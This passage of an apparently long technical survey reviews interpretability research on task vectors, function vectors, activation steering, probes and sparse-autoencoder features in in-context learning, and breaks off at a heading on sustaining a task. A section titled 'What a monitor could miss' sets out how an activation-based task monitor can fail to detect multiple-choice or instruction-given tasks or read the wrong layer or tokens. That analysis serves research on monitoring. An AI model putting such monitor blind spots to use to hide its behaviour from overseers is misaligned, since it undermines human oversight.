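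Matching accuracies don't prove that an operator makes the model behave as demonstrations do. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, based on how closely the model's predictions without demonstrations match its predictions with them. Some of the accuracies also differ. On reversal, Llama-3.2-3B scored 31 percent with the operator and 22 percent with the demonstrations from which the operator was derived, though with 128 test lists some of that difference could be chance.

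### Which tokens need the operator

The comparison with fixed vectors isn't even. A task operator acts at every layer, on every token of the query and on every token of the answer, while a task vector acts once. Xiong and colleagues limited the operator to certain kinds of token in Qwen3-4B, which helps to separate the effect of position from the effect of scaling. The figures are percentages:

| Task | Template, input and answer | Template and answer | Template and input | Template only |
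|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 67 | 67 | 66 | 67 |
| Singular to plural | 71 | 71 | 70 | 72 |
| Write a list in upper case | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a list | 39 | 9 | 18 | 8 |
| Remove duplicates | 17 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| GSM8K | 86 | 85 | 77 | 80 |
| MATH500 | 51 | 54 | 50 | 47 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 33 | 29 | 24 | 22 |

The template tokens are enough for translation, plurals and upper case. They are enough even for putting lists in upper case, where answers run to a dozen letters, perhaps because the first capitals show the model how to continue. Reversal depends on all three kinds of token, but most on the input tokens. Removing duplicates depends more on the answer tokens, as one might expect, since the model has to check each letter against those it has already written. The reasoning tasks also need more than the template tokens, though the differences are small for MATH500.

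The operator succeeds at reversing lists mostly because of the token positions it acts on. When it acted only on the template, it scored 8 percent, not far above the 2 percent that a task vector scored in the same model. On translation, however, the template-only operator scored 67 percent and the task vector 44 percent, so acting on more kinds of token can't explain that difference.

The input and answer tokens don't need operators of their own. When Xiong and colleagues used separate values for each of the first 12 tokens of the input and of the answer, performance on translation didn't change, and performance on reversal in Qwen3-8B fell from 60 to 50 percent, probably because each set of values came from less data.

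Xiong and colleagues also tested the operator's scaling and shift separately at the template tokens, refitting each to work without the other. With either one alone, Qwen3-4B scored zero on all five word and list tasks. They conclude that the two parts work only together. That may be true of operators, but the result doesn't rule out fixed vectors for these tasks, because an ordinary task vector scored 44 percent on translation and 92 percent on upper case in the same model. The shift-only version adds a slightly wrong vector at every layer, and the errors can build up. An ordinary task vector avoids this because it is added at only one layer.

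On GSM8K, scaling alone matched the full template operator at 80 percent accuracy. The shift alone lowered accuracy to 35 percent, from 75 percent with only the query. Reducing certain heads' contributions seems to be enough for the improvement on GSM8K, without copying anything from the demonstrations at the template tokens.

### Sparse and still spread out

To find out which sites matter, Xiong and colleagues switched the operator off at one site at a time. They measured the model's prediction error on the answers it had given with demonstrations, and defined

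importance = (error without the site − error with the full operator) / (error with no operator − error with the full operator)

A site with an importance of 0.1 accounts for a tenth of the operator's benefit. Most sites had values near zero, so the operator is sparse. The sites that mattered differed between tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were mainly template tokens at certain layers for upper case, and a mixture of template, input and some answer tokens for reversal. For duplicates, they were answer tokens in the middle layers.

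When only the most important 1 percent of sites were kept, accuracy was close to zero for nearly every model and list task. With about 20 percent, the models reversed lists and wrote them in upper case almost as well as with the full operator. A model with 32 layers and a query of 15 tokens has 480 sites, so 1 percent is about five sites and 20 percent is 96. A task can therefore be absent from most of the network and still need dozens of sites across layers and tokens. Each site here also includes all the heads in its layer, so the number of components is larger still.

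The extra sites sometimes lowered accuracy. Keeping only 20 percent of sites raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on duplicates from 66 to 83 percent, above the 77 percent it reached with demonstrations. But 83 percent was the highest test result among the fractions tried. When Xiong and colleagues chose the fraction on separate data, they kept 40 percent of sites for this task and accuracy was 75 percent. Across all models and list tasks, that procedure kept an average of two thirds of the sites, many more than the importance maps suggest are needed. The maps can also miss redundant sites.

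### Two vectors at the input

The trouble with fixed vectors depends on where they enter the model. A vector added to a head's output can't scale that output, but a vector added before the first layer passes through every later computation and can have different effects on different queries. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, use this to replace demonstrations in models that take both images and text, and in text-only models. They add two trained vectors to the input embeddings, which are the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer:

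- The readout vector goes to the final prompt token and the words that introduce the answer.
- The context vector goes to most of the other tokens, including those of the question and the image.

Ding and colleagues divide each vector by the square root of the number of tokens that receive it, so a large image doesn't increase the total change. They keep the model's weights fixed and train the vectors on correct answers, using prompts with and without demonstrations. They then use the vectors in prompts without demonstrations.

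Adding to the embeddings of existing tokens can make a head attend more to the image and less to the question, which inserting new tokens can't do within a layer. Inserted tokens multiply the attention on all the original tokens by one common factor, for the same reason that demonstrations do so through w, whereas changing the embeddings changes the original tokens' query vectors and keys.

Adding a single vector to all tokens worked badly, partly because it spread the update evenly while a few tokens had most of the gradient. In Idefics2, an image-and-text model, the final token and the answer cue had 76 percent of the gradient on a flower-recognition task, so changes there would reduce the error most. An even division gave these tokens less than 2 percent of the update and gave nearly all the rest to image tokens with almost no gradient. If 2 tokens out of 128 had all the gradient, a shared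 vector would achieve only √(2/128), or one eighth, of the initial improvement possible from making the same total change at those two tokens alone.

The two groups of tokens also need changes in different directions, which a single vector can't provide. Across 18 text tasks and five language models, the cosine between the two groups' gradients ranged from −0.15 to 0.20, so the gradients were close to perpendicular. Using a separate vector for each group beat sharing one by 44 percentage points in the third of cases with the lowest cosines, and by 28 points in the third with the highest. Splitting the tokens into text and image instead was less effective, and using three or seven vectors brought no further gain.

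Ding and colleagues then added the trained vectors to Idefics2, separately and together, on a set of questions about photographs. Without either vector, the right answer often ranked first among the possible answers, but the model almost never gave it. Adding the readout vector alone made the model answer. Adding the context vector alone moved the right answer up the ranking but rarely changed the output. Accuracy was highest with both. Most of the readout vector's effect on the final token was the same for every prompt, while the context vector's effect became specific to each prompt from the middle layers on. Ding and colleagues conclude that the readout vector sets the form of the answer and the context vector helps bring in evidence from the question and image.

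On Hendel and colleagues' original 18 text tasks, the two vectors reached an average accuracy of 91.5 percent, compared with 90.8 for 15 demonstrations, 75.8 for task vectors and 48.2 for function vectors. On the photograph questions, Idefics2 scored 73 percent with the two vectors and at most 68 with demonstrations. But the vectors were trained on up to 256 labelled examples per text task and 1,000 per image task, far more than the prompts with demonstrations contained. These results show only what a fixed change at the input can make a model do.

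Ding and colleagues did not try switching case both ways or reversing a list, so it isn't known whether two vectors at the input would succeed where a single task vector fails.

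## Reading a task representation

Someone reading a model's activity without changing it might want to know the task or the answer. For a prompt that pairs countries with capitals and ends in "Peru →", the task is "give the capital" and the answer is "Lima". Activity at the arrow can identify the task without encoding "Lima", so it matters which of the two a method reads.

Trained probes are the most direct way to read the task. They work at nearly every format token, even where patching fails, so they may be enough for a monitor that only has to recognise the task. But a probe needs labelled training examples, and it assigns every prompt to one of the tasks it was trained on. Cheng and Zhang's probe, which classified prompts into eight tasks, would have given one of those eight labels to a prompt for a ninth task. The logit lens needs no training, but it produces candidates for the next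 word, not task names.

### When the logit lens misses the answer

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared the logit lens with steering on 12 tasks, from antonyms and capitals to spelling a word backwards. It tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, which makes 72 combinations of task and model. Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =".

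Nadaf's function vectors are not sums of attention heads' outputs. They are differences between two averages of the residual stream at the final prompt token:

v = mean(h, with five demonstrations) − mean(h, without demonstrations)

Each average covers 15 prompts. Nadaf added a multiple of v at one layer of a new prompt without demonstrations, tried many layers and strengths, and kept the best accuracy. The logit lens went on the same kind of prompt without steering. It succeeded on a query if the first token of the correct answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens. Either method passed if it succeeded on more than 10 percent of queries:

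| | Steering passes | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens passes | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf mostly found cases where steering could produce the answer but the lens could not read it, and had expected the reverse. For capitals in the base version of Llama, steering reached 88 percent with the best template, while the right capital appeared in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6 percent of queries at any layer.

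However, the two numbers come from different runs. Without steering, this model gave the right capital only 8 percent of the time, so there is little reason to expect "Lima" in its activity. Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and the highest score for capitals in Llama was still only 7.8 percent. At the last layer the logit lens is the model's own output, so it would show the capital if that were the next token. Either the capital usually came later in the answer, or Nadaf tested for a different version of the token, such as one without the preceding space. The steering score counted an answer anywhere in the first five generated tokens, so "the city of Lima" would pass even though its first token is "the".

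In Mistral, steering often made the answer readable with the lens. On the object-colour task, it raised the instruction-tuned version's lens score from about 1 percent to 92 percent. Nadaf suggests that the vectors add the answer to Mistral's activity but only redirect the computation in Llama and Gemma. A simpler explanation may be that steered Mistral gives the answer immediately, while the other models often don't.

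The 10 percent threshold also affects the counts. Naming a word's first letter in Gemma counts as readable in the base version, where the lens scored 10.5 percent, but not in the instruction-tuned version, where it scored 8.1. Steering reached 100 percent in both. The scoring for this task was also lenient. It accepted any output that contained the right letter, so a model that repeated "apple" would pass. First letters account for three of the ten cases where only steering worked. A fourth, naming the category of a thing in base Llama, passes only with the best templates and averages 8.5 percent over all eight. Two of the three cases where only the lens worked involve reversing the sentiment of a phrase. For these, Nadaf scored the lens on a choice between positive and negative, which guessing would often get right.

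So the counts of 10 and 3 are rough. The capitals case does show that a monitor reading one token with the logit lens can miss an answer that steering is about to produce. It doesn't show that the task is unreadable, because Nadaf tested only for answers. Every template names its task, so a probe could probably have recognised the task easily.

### A stronger decoder and its control

The logit lens might miss an answer that the model stores in another form. Nadaf first tried a tuned lens, which learns to rescale and shift each layer's activity before the output layer processes it. This closed one of 14 gaps (the preprint gives both 10 and 14 as the number of cases). A small two-layer neural network did better. Nadaf trained it to predict the answer from the activity on 80 percent of each task's inputs and tested it on the rest.

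A network like this can score well without reading anything about the particular query, for example by learning which answers are common. Nadaf therefore trained a second network on the same activity with the answers shuffled among the inputs. The real probe had to reach 10 percent and beat this control by at least 5 points. These are the ten cases, in percent:

| Model | Task | Steering, best template | Logit lens | Probe | Control |
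|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Capital | 88 | 6 | 40 | 13 |
| Llama base | Category | 40 | 2 | 44 | 18 |
| Llama instruct | First letter | 96 | 5 | 49 | 31 |
| Gemma instruct | First letter | 100 | 8 | 91 | 35 |
| Mistral instruct | Capital | 54 | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Llama base | First letter | 46 | 0 | 33 | 31 |
| Llama base | Colour | 48 | 2 | 82 | 88 |
| Gemma instruct | Colour | 90 | 6 | 88 | 93 |
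| Mistral instruct | Colour | 88 | 7 | 88 | 99 |
| Mistral instruct | Synonym | 44 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The probe closed the first five gaps. Nadaf says that no decoder tried closed the other five, and considers them the strongest evidence that steering can work through activity that decoders can't read.

The colour cases can't support that, because the task has only about eight possible colours and a list of ten guesses can include all of them. The control scored 88 to 99 percent without any real link between objects and colours, which left the real probe almost no room to do better. The control prevented a false claim that the probe had read the colours, but it can't show that they were unreadable.

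The synonym case is weak for a different reason. The probe trained on about 70 words, and most answers to the test words were probably not among its training labels, so it had no good way to learn to output them. This would also explain why the supposedly stronger probe scored zero on capitals in base Gemma, where the logit lens found 93 percent, but it makes the probe's 40 percent on capitals in base Llama rather puzzling. A probe that only had to name the task would avoid this problem, because it could see examples of every label in training.

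### Turning a vector into words

The logit lens can sometimes show what a vector does. It turned Todd and colleagues' capitals vector into a list of capital cities, but Nadaf's vectors were far less readable. On average, only 0.3 to 3.5 percent of their top 50 tokens were correct answers for the task, depending on the model. The past-tense vector in base Llama gave fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday", although steering with such vectors was 89 percent accurate on average. The exception was the first-letter vector, whose top tokens were about 82 percent single characters.

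Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation instead of answers. This fits Todd and colleagues' finding that vectors rebuilt from their most likely words mostly fail. But the output layer is meant to decode the last layer's activity, and many of these vectors worked best much earlier. In base Llama, the capitals vector worked best at layer 6.5 of 32 on average. A meaningless list of words may therefore only mean that the output layer is unsuited to decoding activity from that depth. Using such lists to check vectors would discard many that work.

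### Comparing directions

If two vectors point the same way, they should do the same thing, so an observer could compare an unknown vector with a library of known ones. Nadaf tested this by taking a vector from one template and using it in the seven others for the same task. Transfer was good in base Llama:

| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Singular to plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |
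| Present to past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Country to capital | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |

Among tasks that steering could induce at all, the average loss was 2 to 6 points in each of the six models. Whether the two templates had the same style, such as two questions, or different styles, such as a question and a line of code, made no measurable difference. The vector's accuracy in its own template best predicted how well it would transfer. That accuracy varied a lot. For antonyms in base Llama, it ranged from 10 to 92 percent across templates.

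The similarity between two templates' vectors barely predicted transfer accuracy. The correlation was between −0.20 and 0.13, and after accounting for the task, similarity explained at most another 1.1 percent of the variance. Vectors for spelling words backwards were the most alike, with 80 percent of their variation on average along a single direction, yet they hardly worked in most models.

The good transfer is limited evidence that the vector encodes the task, because a prompt such as "What is the antonym of hot?" already specifies the task. The vector might only need to make the model answer at once with a single word. Nadaf found that steering worked best on tasks the model could already do fairly well from the bare template, which fits this explanation. Putting the antonym vector into a template for capitals would test it, because the model would name the capital if the vector only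 prompted a short answer.

### The same concept in another format

*Causality ≠ Invariance* made a larger change to the prompt by presenting seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms and cause-and-effect pairs, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English. Each combination of concept and format had 50 prompts, for 1,050 in all. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion), so some of this evidence comes from larger models than usual.

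Open-ended and multiple-choice prompts produced nearly orthogonal function vectors for the same concept. Within one type of format, vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the largest Llama model. An earlier preprint, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), found that multiple-choice prompts clustered together even when their concepts differed. Comparing these vectors would therefore reveal the question format much more easily than the concept.

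This makes sense because the two prompt formats require different outputs at the final prompt token. In an antonym task, the model has to produce the antonym itself if the prompt is open-ended, but the letter of an option if it is multiple choice.

To find a more stable signal, the researchers scored every attention head by how well its activity grouped prompts by concept. For each pair of prompts p and p′, they computed the cosine similarity of head i's two outputs. They then measured the rank correlation ρ between these similarities and a variable that is 1 if the two prompts share a concept and 0 if they don't:

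scoreᵢ = ρ( cos(aᵢ(p), aᵢ(p′)), same concept(p, p′) )

A concept vector is the sum of the top-scoring heads' outputs. The top 100 concept heads and the top 100 function-vector heads had only 6 heads in common in the largest Llama model and 39 in the smaller Qwen model. Concept vectors grouped mainly by concept, though they still carried some information about format, with a similarity of 0.55 within a format type. The heads were chosen for their stability across these same formats, so a new format would be a fairer test.

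Steering shows the difference clearly. The researchers gave the models prompts with three examples of one concept followed by two of English-to-French translation, then tried to steer them back to the first concept. In one antonym prompt, the query was "salty". Without steering, the largest Llama model gave 49 percent probability to the start of a French translation and 2 percent to "sweet". These are the tokens that gained most, in percentage points:

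| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The French pieces probably begin "sucré" and "doux", which both mean sweet. That function vector carried both the concept and the answer language, while the multiple-choice function vector mostly produced punctuation. The concept vector led to the same English word each time. This is a single query, but the averages show a similar pattern. Function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

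Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without demonstrations. They seem to strengthen a concept already in the prompt, but they can't introduce one. The researchers suggest that these heads may detect the concept for other heads to act on, or may belong to a backup circuit that plays no part in the usual computation. A monitor could use the heads in either case, but if they belong to a backup circuit, they might not reflect changes to the task the model actually performs.

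### Demonstrations and instructions

A user can also state the task in an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city." *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended Todd and colleagues' method to such instructions on about 50 simple tasks. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the researchers replaced it with either random text that was equally probable, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. When the prompt had no demonstrations or instructions, adding the resulting vector raised accuracy in the best models from below 20 percent to above 50 percent.

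The top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions had 7 heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so demonstrations and instructions seem to use partly overlapping mechanisms. The top heads for instructions had smaller individual effects than those for demonstrations, which suggests that the instruction signal is spread across more heads.

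The overlap between the heads used for instructions and those used for demonstrations is asymmetrical. Davidson and colleagues built mixed vectors by choosing heads with one kind of prompt and averaging their outputs over the other. The vectors usually worked better when the heads were chosen with instructions and the outputs came from demonstrations than when the two were swapped. So the heads that matter for instructions also carry some of the task when the prompt has demonstrations, but the main demonstration heads contribute less when it has instructions. A monitor built only on demonstration heads would probably be poor at recognising tasks given as instructions.

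Adding both vectors at the same layer generally gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for which the chosen layer worked poorly. Davidson and colleagues take the gain as evidence that the vectors contain different information. But some models did about as well when they added the same vector twice, so part of the gain comes from adding a larger vector. Comparing the two vectors together with a single vector at its best strength would separate these effects.

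Their method also can't rule out a common representation elsewhere in the model, as they acknowledge. It finds only heads that change the answer, so it could miss heads such as those behind concept vectors.

### Different directions with the same effect

Nadaf's vectors work across templates, while function vectors change almost completely between question formats. Both results can hold because dissimilar vectors can have the same effect. For example, if a later component responds to the sum of two numbers in the residual stream, adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) raises that sum by the same amount, although the two vectors are perpendicular. Nadaf cites Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, who found over 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

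The changes to the prompt also differ in size. "The capital of Peru is" and "capital(Peru) =" both have the answer "Lima", so a vector from one is useful in the other. Multiple choice changes the answer to a letter. The French prompts fall in between, since they keep the open-ended question but change the language of the answer. Their function vectors led to French antonyms. A task vector seems to transfer as long as the new prompt needs the same kind of output. But the two studies built their vectors differently, and only Nadaf's templates name the task, so the size of the change may not fully explain the results.

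### Task features in a sparse autoencoder

All these comparisons treat a vector as a single direction. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activity down into parts. It turns an activity vector x into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the few that remain:

f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here σ sets negative values to zero, and each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. Training usually minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts where it is most active.

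Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used this method mainly on Gemma-1 2B, which has 18 layers. They found two groups of features:

- Task-execution features are active just before the model performs a task. In prompts with demonstrations, 89.8 percent of their total activity was on the arrows. In ordinary text, one for antonyms is active on "and" in phrases such as "local and remote".
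- Task-detection features are active where the text has just completed a task. On average, 96.8 percent of their activity was on the answers in the demonstrations.

Removing the detection features reduced the activity of the matching execution features on most tasks, even with attention patterns held fixed. The exceptions were naming a person's profession and forming the gerund, where the two groups of features were only weakly linked. The overall result agrees with Bakalova and colleagues' finding that the final token gathers information from the answers, and the features make some of that information readable.

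Reading a task vector this way was harder than it sounds. When Kharlapenko and colleagues put one straight into the autoencoder, they got more than ten active features, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vector steered the model less well. A task vector is an average over many prompts, while the autoencoder had learned from individual activations. The researchers therefore adjusted the feature strengths θ directly to minimise

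loss(θ) = −log P(correct answers, steering with v(θ)) + λ Σ|θᵢ|

where v(θ) is the vector rebuilt from those strengths. This removed 50 to 80 percent of the active features and kept the vector's effect. Most of the remaining features that had a strong effect on one task did little for unrelated ones, though translation tasks shared a general feature.

The procedure needs the correct answers, so researchers can use it to explain a vector for a known task but not to identify an unknown one. Once they have found a feature, a monitor could check for it in new prompts without the answers, but it would have to check for many features. Kharlapenko and colleagues often found several competing features for one task, and they had to disable several hundred features, counted separately for each type of token, to damage performance badly. Their search covered only layers 10 to 17 and simple word tasks.

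### What a monitor could miss

Suppose someone builds a monitor to detect when a model starts giving antonyms, using the function vector from English demonstrations. The monitor measures how far the activity at the final prompt token, at one layer, points in that vector's direction. It would probably miss multiple-choice prompts, because their function vectors are nearly perpendicular to those of open-ended prompts. It might also miss instructions, since most of the top heads differ from those for demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues expect similar trouble with prompts that combine several ways of specifying a task or deliberately obscure it.

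A monitor can also miss information by reading the wrong tokens. At the final prompt token, it may detect only the first part of a two-part answer in usable form, and the next part appears at a later comma. A monitor that checks the answers in the demonstrations for execution features would find little, because those features are active mainly on the arrows. A monitor that looks for the answer itself has to keep reading as the model writes, or it will miss a capital that the model names only after writing "the city of".

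A reading taken at a single layer may be too early or too late. In Nadaf's experiments, answers typically first became readable with the logit lens at layer 22 or later, often ten or more layers after the layer where adding a vector worked best. A monitor in the early layers would need a probe for the task, because the answer isn't yet in a form the output layer can decode.

Concept heads look like the best basis for a monitor that has to work across formats, but *Causality ≠ Invariance* used them only to group prompts and steer models. None of these studies measured how many tasks a monitor would miss or how often it would give a false alarm. A useful first test would be to train a monitor on demonstrations and instructions, then try it on multiple-choice prompts.

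## Changing, removing and controlling a task

Controlling a task means changing what the model does, whereas monitoring only requires recognising the task. Control can have four aims: starting a task in a prompt without demonstrations, replacing a task that the demonstrations still show, removing a task, or keeping one going through a long answer. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a vector that makes a model give antonyms in a prompt without demonstrations may be too weak to override demonstrations of another task, and removing that vector may not stop a model from giving antonyms after it has seen ten pairs of them.

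| Aim | Where a change has worked | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Start a task | The final prompt token, at one well-chosen layer | The model continues as before, or gives a wrong answer of the right kind |
| Replace a task | The final prompt token, or the outputs of every demonstration | The old task's answer, or a mixture of both tasks |
| Remove a task | Many heads or features together, with damage to other tasks likely | The old answer survives, or the model stops working properly |
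| Sustain a task | The token before each new part of the answer | The first part is right and later parts are wrong |

### Starting a task

Starting a task is the easiest of the four, because nothing in the prompt competes with the new vector. Success still depends on what the model can already do. In Nadaf's six models, accuracy before steering correlated with accuracy during steering at 0.72 to 0.87, so steering may fail because the model is weak at the task rather than because of the vector.

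A test on negated sentences shows how much the choice of task matters. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, took sentences from a collection of reviews and gave GPT-J and Qwen3-4B two kinds of task. One was to find the negation word. The other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the negation word is "not", and it negates "call customer service often". The models had to copy out the scope, put brackets around it or give its last word. These are their accuracies with ten demonstrations, in percent, next to a baseline that uses simple heuristics:

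| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 64.5 | 65.1 | not given |
| Find the negation word | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5 | 32.6 | 56.9 |

Yanaka and Yamamoto then removed the demonstrations and tried function vectors and task vectors at each layer. On sentences that the model had got right with demonstrations, GPT-J with the best vectors found the negation word about 90 percent of the time and Qwen about 80 percent, but accuracy on scope was between 0 and 50 percent.

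The success with negation words is less impressive than it looks, because every sentence contained "not", "no" or "n't". A vector that only made those three words likely would often give the right answer. As with capital cities, much of the success can come from favouring the set of possible answers. Finding the scope of the negation, by contrast, requires the model to analyse the particular sentence.

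Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the failures on scope may occur because models have difficulty recognising that the task is to extract several words, or because they don't infer scope from the examples. The first can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors also had very little effect in GPT-J when the answer was only the last word. Task vectors did better than function vectors on scope, perhaps because a task vector replaces the activity at a site, which also deletes earlier results that point to a different answer, while a function vector is added and leaves them in place.

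### Replacing a task that the demonstrations still show

Hendel and colleagues overrode conflicting demonstrations by replacing one vector at the final arrow. Adding a vector instead leaves the information from the demonstrations in place, so the added vector has to outweigh it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how much steering that takes.

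Bigelow and colleagues' main experiments concern character traits instead of word tasks. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. The prompt included up to 128 demonstrations that answered such questions the way a person with a particular trait, such as psychopathy or narcissism, might. The steering vector was the average difference in activity between answers that fit the trait and answers that don't. They multiplied this vector by a strength m and added it at one layer. A positive m pushes the model towards the trait and a negative m pushes it away.

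If p is the probability of an answer that fits the trait and N is the number of demonstrations, the formula is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. On the right, b is the model's initial leaning (negative for a trait it normally avoids), a is the effect of one unit of steering, and the last term is the evidence from the demonstrations.

The sum comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior odds by a factor comparing how well each hypothesis explains the evidence. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. Earlier studies found that each further example helps a model less, so Bigelow and colleagues let the nth example add A/n^α. The total for N examples is then about γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α), whereas it would grow in proportion to N if every example counted equally. The steering term assumes that a linear classifier could read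 the log odds from the model's activity. Adding m times a fixed vector to that activity would then change the log odds in proportion to m.

Suppose that a = 2, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. These values are invented, but they keep the arithmetic simple, because the evidence from N demonstrations is then √N. With 16 demonstrations and no steering, the log odds are −4 + 4 = 0, so the model gives the trait's answer half the time. Steering with m = −1 lowers the log odds to −2 and the probability to 12 percent. Other combinations give these probabilities, in percent:

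| Demonstrations | m = −2 | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 1 | under 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | under 1 | 2 | 12 | 50 |
| 16 | 2 | 12 | 50 | 88 |
| 64 | 50 | 88 | 98 | over 99 |

The number of demonstrations at which the trait becomes more likely than not is

N* = [ −(a·m + b) / γ ]^(1/(1−α))

In the example, this number is 4 demonstrations for m = 1, 16 without steering, 36 for m = −1 and 64 for m = −2. A small change in steering has a large effect near these values and almost none far from them. One unit of steering moves the probability by 38 percentage points at 16 demonstrations, but by less than 2 at 64.

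The formula fits well. For each trait and model, Bigelow and colleagues estimated the four constants from 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of demonstrations, averaging over 100 prompts for each combination. At steering strengths left out of the estimate, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98, averaged over five traits. The correlation for the crossover point N* was 0.97 in Llama and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for the probabilities was also 0.98, so the result extends beyond the small models used in most research on task representations.

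Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve because many of the probabilities lie on a long plateau near 1, where any sensible curve would fit. The crossover points are a harder test. Most of the strengths left out of the estimate also lay between strengths that were included. The fit therefore shows mainly that the formula interpolates well, and only for averages over many prompts.

Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change in the model's prior belief and demonstrations as evidence. The formula can't confirm that interpretation, because the steering term, a·m, is one term in a sum and would fit equally well if it were called evidence. The results support the claim that the two influences add on the log scale, but they don't show which components of the model add them.

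All the demonstrations in these experiments also showed the same trait, and the alternative was the model's default behaviour, so the experiments did not test replacing one demonstrated task with another. The experiment closest to an ordinary in-context task was a sentiment test in which the demonstrations permuted the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results, though the model needed many more demonstrations to adopt the new labels.

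Addition can override only a limited number of demonstrations. In the invented example, reaching even odds takes m = −3 against 100 demonstrations and m = −4 against 144. In the experiments with Llama, the formula held for strengths between −3 and 3 on three traits and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the other two. Outside those ranges, the probability drifted to 50 percent regardless of the number of demonstrations.

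Replacing the vector at the final arrow may avoid this limit, because it deletes the evidence accumulated there instead of having to outweigh it. Repeating Hendel and colleagues' conflict test with 4, 16 and 64 demonstrations would test this.

### Removing a task

Removing a task should leave the model as it would be if the demonstrations had not shown that task. Accuracy on the task should therefore fall to its zero-shot level, while accuracy on other demonstrated tasks stays the same. A fall in accuracy alone is poor evidence of removal, because almost any damage to the model would also lower accuracy.

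Switching off the heads that carry a task fails the second condition, because the model uses the same heads for many tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that ablating them weakened learning from demonstrations in general. Sparse autoencoder features are more specific to a task, but Kharlapenko and colleagues had to disable several hundred of them to damage performance badly.

Part of the difficulty may be self-repair, in which other components compensate for one that a researcher has ablated. Suppose that a head adds 1.0 nat to the preference for the right answer. Without compensation, ablating it should lower the preference by 1.0. If the preference falls by only 0.4, the rest of the model has made up 0.6 nats, or 60 percent:

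self-repair = direct contribution of the head − total fall after ablation

Compensation can arise in at least two ways. Later heads that read the ablated head's output receive a different input, and may increase their own contribution to the same answer. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before the output layer, so removing one part of the vector gives the remaining parts more weight. For example, rescaling (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). If an ablation removes the first component, rescaling (0, 4) gives (0, 1). The second component grows by a quarter even if no later head changes its output.

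In self-repair, the remaining components contribute more after an ablation, whereas redundant components were already contributing before it. Liu set to zero the heads that pushed hardest for a wrong label, but the damage remained, which either self-repair or redundancy could explain. Comparing the other heads' contributions before and after the ablation would distinguish the two. In both cases, testing heads one at a time underestimates how many must be ablated to remove a task.

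Another approach is to remove a direction. If v is the task's vector, a researcher can delete the part of the activity h that lies along it:

h ← h − (h·v / v·v) v

Projecting out v removes however much of it is present, while subtracting a fixed multiple of v may remove too little or too much. But projection removes only that direction, so deleting the function vector for open-ended prompts would leave the nearly perpendicular one for multiple-choice prompts almost unchanged.

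Bigelow and colleagues' negative steering directly tests whether steering can suppress a trait that demonstrations induce. The steered model needed more demonstrations before it showed the trait, so steering delayed the trait more than it removed it. With long prompts, the probability of the trait's answer stayed near its maximum at every strength in the range where steering worked predictably.

Stronger steering lowered the probability to 50 percent, but a broken model that always answers "no" would get the same score, because the trait's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half. Someone who saw only the fall from 98 to 50 percent might mistake it for partial suppression. Bigelow and colleagues measured only answers about the trait in these runs, so we don't know how the steering affected unrelated tasks.

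### Sustaining a task

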